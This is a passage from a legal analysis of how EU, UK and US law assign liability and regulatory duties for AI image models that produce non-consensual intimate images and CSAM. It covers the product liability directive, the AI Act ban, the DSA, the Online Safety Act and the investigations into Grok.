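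A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence looks weak for image models, since Okawa and colleagues published work on combining concepts in 2023. Member states may also remove the defence for some products.

### Open models and the people who change them

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model is therefore exempt. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers probably isn't, especially if its licence restricts how people may use the weights. A business that builds a hobbyist's model into its own product is liable for the whole product, including the model.

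People who fine-tune a model can count as its manufacturer under the directive, but only if they modify it substantially, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supply it commercially. Someone who posts an altered copy for free would usually fall outside the directive, regardless of how much harm the copy causes.

Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. Read literally, this rule could help someone who fine-tunes a model to make nude images avoid being treated as the manufacturer, if the developer's risk assessment had predicted that use. The developer could still argue that its own product wasn't defective when it left its control. A careful risk assessment could therefore leave the victim with nobody to sue, which lawmakers presumably did not intend.

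Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. That helps people who can't tell at first which model made a picture of them, as happened to the teenagers who sued over an app in the United States.

### What the missing directive would have done

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. For claims based on fault, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

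Those rules would have helped most with the harms that the product directive leaves out. Someone who is humiliated by a picture of herself, but not made ill, has to use the law of one of 27 countries, which may protect privacy, reputation or a person's right to their own image. The outcome could therefore depend heavily on where she lives. She may also have to prove the company's fault without the new presumptions.

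Data protection law fills part of this gap. A recognisable picture of a person is personal data, even if it is fake, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. But the claimant has to show that the company itself broke the rules, and the company may argue that the user decided what to do with the photograph.

### The AI Act's new ban

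The European Parliament added the ban to the EU's AI Act after the Grok scandal and pressure from 57 of its members, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped negotiate it, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. That description fits apps built to undress people, but whether the ban applies to a general image model depends on the model's safeguards.

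The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. It forbids companies to market a system that makes CSAM, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, in two situations:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct misuse.

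A general model is therefore not illegal merely because it can produce forbidden pictures. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Its examples include cleaning data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and giving people ways to report abuse.

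The word "demonstrably" matters to developers because a company can hardly demonstrate that its safeguards work without testing them. The AI Act therefore gives companies a reason to measure their leak rates, which the liability directive does not. The recitals don't set a maximum leak rate. A regulator might accept a service that leaks one picture in a million requests, but "reproducible" could also describe a prompt that works once in every hundred tries. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comments until 8 January 2027.

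The phrase "significant technical modification" is also hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed nearly all the protection from Creţu and colleagues' filtered models. If regulators regard such fine-tuning as significant, a developer can lawfully publish weights whose protection won't last. If they don't, there may be very few legal ways to publish a capable open-weight model. According to the recitals, regulators should take open-source releases into account when judging how a developer responds to misuse, which suggests that regulators won't expect developers to recall copies they can't reach. But the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

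The ban covers only visible intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it mostly doesn't apply to images of people in bikinis or revealing clothes. Much of what users asked Grok to do would therefore remain lawful under this rule, at least for pictures of adults.

The ban on use also applies only to someone who uses a system professionally in order to make the forbidden material. It doesn't cover accidental generation, and the AI Act leaves private, non-professional activity to other laws. The recitals leave room for safety testing with CSAM, but only where national law gives testers a defence.

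Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, a European Commission press release from 2 December, adds that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. A victim who proves a breach of the ban might also be able to use it to establish a defect under the product liability rules, if the court accepts that the ban is a product safety requirement.

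The day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU. It was too soon to judge the law, but the finding gives an idea of the work ahead for regulators.

The AI Act's other duties do less to stop forbidden pictures. Makers of large general-purpose models, which can include image models, must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A mark can help a platform find a fake nude, but telling viewers that the image is fake may matter little to the person shown in it.

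### What platforms owe under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs websites that carry other people's content. Like Section 230, it protects a host from liability for a user's illegal picture, but its protection ends if the host learns of the picture and doesn't remove it promptly. It covers only content that users provide, so X would struggle to rely on it for pictures that Grok made and posted from its own account.

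Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. They can therefore break the law by ignoring a foreseeable danger, even if they remove every reported picture. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

X has published three of these annual assessments, and none mentions Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right for the version that altered photographs in replies on X, since users never had to leave the site, but it is less obvious for the separate Grok app.

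This omission could also affect how regulators apply the AI Act. When an AI system is built into a very large platform, regulators are supposed to start with the platform's DSA risk assessment. If the platform can leave the system out of that assessment, regulators have no assessment of the system to start from.

The DSA offers victims some compensation, but only if they use the service and the company caused their loss by breaking its duties. The Commission has also begun using the DSA against the businesses that lead people to nudification apps. On the day the AI Act ban began, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading.

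### The United Kingdom's rules for platforms

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, and to remove such material quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act doesn't give victims a claim for compensation.

Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. The duties in the UK's Online Safety Act mostly concern what happens on a platform. A website that makes pictures for one user at a time, with no way to share them or search the internet, can fall outside most of the act, although it needs age checks if it produces pornography. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots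 under the duties on illegal content.

Enforcement against small foreign websites is also weak. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, described the problems in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt or block a service only while it is still breaking its duties, so a site can block British visitors when an investigation begins and quietly let them back in later. Ofcom also can't get such an order just because a company hasn't paid its fine, and it struggles to recover money from companies with no assets in the UK. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could let Ofcom seek orders in advance and act faster in urgent cases. These weaknesses matter less with X, which has an established business to protect.

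### British crimes and British compensation

British criminal law applies at an earlier stage than the platform rules, because it covers making an image. It has long been a crime to make a realistic sexual image of a child, with a camera or a computer. Since February 2026, it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if the user never shares it. The definition of an intimate image can include a person in underwear, so it is wider than the EU's ban, but it is less clear how courts will treat a bikini.

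Once it is in force, the Crime and Policing Act's offence covering CSAM tools will also apply to toolmakers. In January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that the same legislation would criminalise tools designed to make intimate images of adults without consent. Neither measure is well suited to a company whose general-purpose model merely has poor filters.

Victims who want compensation from that company have to rely mainly on older law. A negligence claim requires much the same proof as in the United States. Another person's crime similarly makes the claim harder to win, although English courts can make exceptions, for example when the defendant created the danger. The victim's distress must amount to a recognised psychiatric illness, as under the EU directive.

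Britain also has strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the EU's old directive. The Act is poorly suited to software delivered over the internet, and the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has been reviewing it. Until Parliament changes the law, the colleague in the earlier example would find it much harder to win a claim in London than in Paris.

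Data protection and privacy claims may be more useful, because victims can recover money for distress alone. The company can still argue, as xAI has in Jess Asato's case, that it didn't choose what users asked for.

### What regulators have done about Grok

The European Commission opened a DSA investigation into Grok on X in January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, including the risk of CSAM. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treated the investigation as still undecided.

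The case against X looks strong if Vergnolle describes its risk reports accurately, because the Commission wouldn't need to prove who caused each picture. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Team size is weak evidence of how often a filter fails, but it is relevant to whether the company took the risk seriously.

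The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches of the DSA, not for Grok's pictures. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed fixes for those breaches in July 2026.

Ofcom also opened an investigation in January into whether X assessed the risks of illegal content, protected people from intimate images and CSAM, and removed them quickly. Ofcom said early on that it couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because of how the act treats chatbots. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in mid-October. It was also pressing X about hate and terrorist content at that time, and still had serious concerns despite some improvement, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns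 X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Data protection authorities started their own cases in February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees X for the EU because X's European base is in Dublin, opened an inquiry into Grok's sexualised images. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X and xAI. These cases could cover making a picture as well as publishing it, because a company needs a lawful reason to process someone's photograph. For a company of this size, the maximum GDPR fine is 4% of worldwide turnover.

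French prosecutors are treating the matter as a possible crime. They suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 report that Vergnolle cites. This is only a suspicion, but it concerns Musk's intent, which none of the regulators has to prove.

### Who answers for what

The table compares the main legal risks for each actor. The EU column assumes that the product reaches the market on or after 9 December 2026. Courts have not yet tested most of the American legal theories.

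| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strict liability for injury or illness if the model is a defective commercial product; fines if a system it markets lacks adequate safeguards | Negligence and data protection claims; tool crimes only if it built the tool for abuse | Claims for defective design and negligence; state action over false safety claims |
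| Deployer | The same as a developer if it sells the product as its own; risk duties if it runs a very large platform | Online Safety Act duties if users can share content; data protection claims | Similar claims to a developer, with Section 230 in dispute; 48-hour removal duty for platforms |
| Person who adapts open weights | Strict liability only for a substantial, commercial modification; AI Act ban if they market an abuse tool | Up to five years in prison for a CSAM tool, once that offence is in force | CSAM law if they make such images; some state laws on nudification tools |
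| User | National criminal law, which must cover sharing harmful sexual deepfakes by June 2027 | A crime to make CSAM, or to make or request an adult intimate image without consent | A federal crime to make CSAM or to publish an adult intimate image without consent |

Victims seeking compensation from the developer of a commercial product now have the clearest route in the EU, provided that they are ill. In the United States, victims can seek far more money and a jury trial, but they must first overcome Section 230 and the argument that the user was the real cause of the harm. British victims have neither the EU's presumptions nor the prospect of damages as large as those in the United States, although British law is the toughest of the three on users who make intimate images of adults without sharing them.

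The deployer is the most exposed to regulatory action because it controls the filters. A fine of 7% or 10% of worldwide turnover would matter to a large company even if damages for one victim did not. A small nudification website may ignore fines and damages, so blocking orders and action by app stores could do more to stop it.

The person who adapts open weights is the hardest to hold responsible. Criminal courts can punish them if the police find them, but someone who works anonymously and charges nothing will rarely be worth suing. The victim may then sue the original developer, who can cite the modification in its defence. If the developer used reasonable safeguards and the modification was significant, the victim may have no one to claim compensation from in any of the three legal systems.
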